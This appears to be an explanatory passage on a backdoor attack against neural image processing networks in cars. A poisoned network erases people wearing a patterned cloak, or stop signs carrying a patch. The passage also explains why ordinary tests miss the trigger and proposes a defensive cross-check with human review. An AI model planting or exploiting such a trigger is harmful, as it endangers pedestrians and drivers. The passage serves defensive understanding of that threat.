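*Neural Invisibility Cloak* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack hidden in ISP networks that reduce noise and improve pictures. The attacker is either a dishonest supplier who trains the network or somebody who tampers with part of its training data. The altered network processed ordinary scenes normally, but when a person wore a cloak with a certain pattern, it removed that person from the picture and filled the space with plausible background. In real-world tests, the detector never found the cloaked person, and the pictures deceived 73% of volunteers.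 A version that used a small patch instead of a cloak removed stop signs.

Calculating how much the pipeline amplifies small changes would not reveal a hidden trigger in the network, because the network responds normally to every small change except one particular pattern. Regression tests on ordinary recordings would also miss it, since the output is correct until the pattern appears. Zhu and colleagues propose searching the network for hidden triggers and report partial success.

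If a car's software can read the RAW frames, it can run a simpler check. It can convert a sample of them with a fixed demosaicing step and gamma curve, run the detector on these plain images, and compare the boxes with those from the neural ISP's images. A person should review any pedestrians or signs detected only in the plain images, because an attack or an overly strong noise filter could have removed them from the neural ISP's version.
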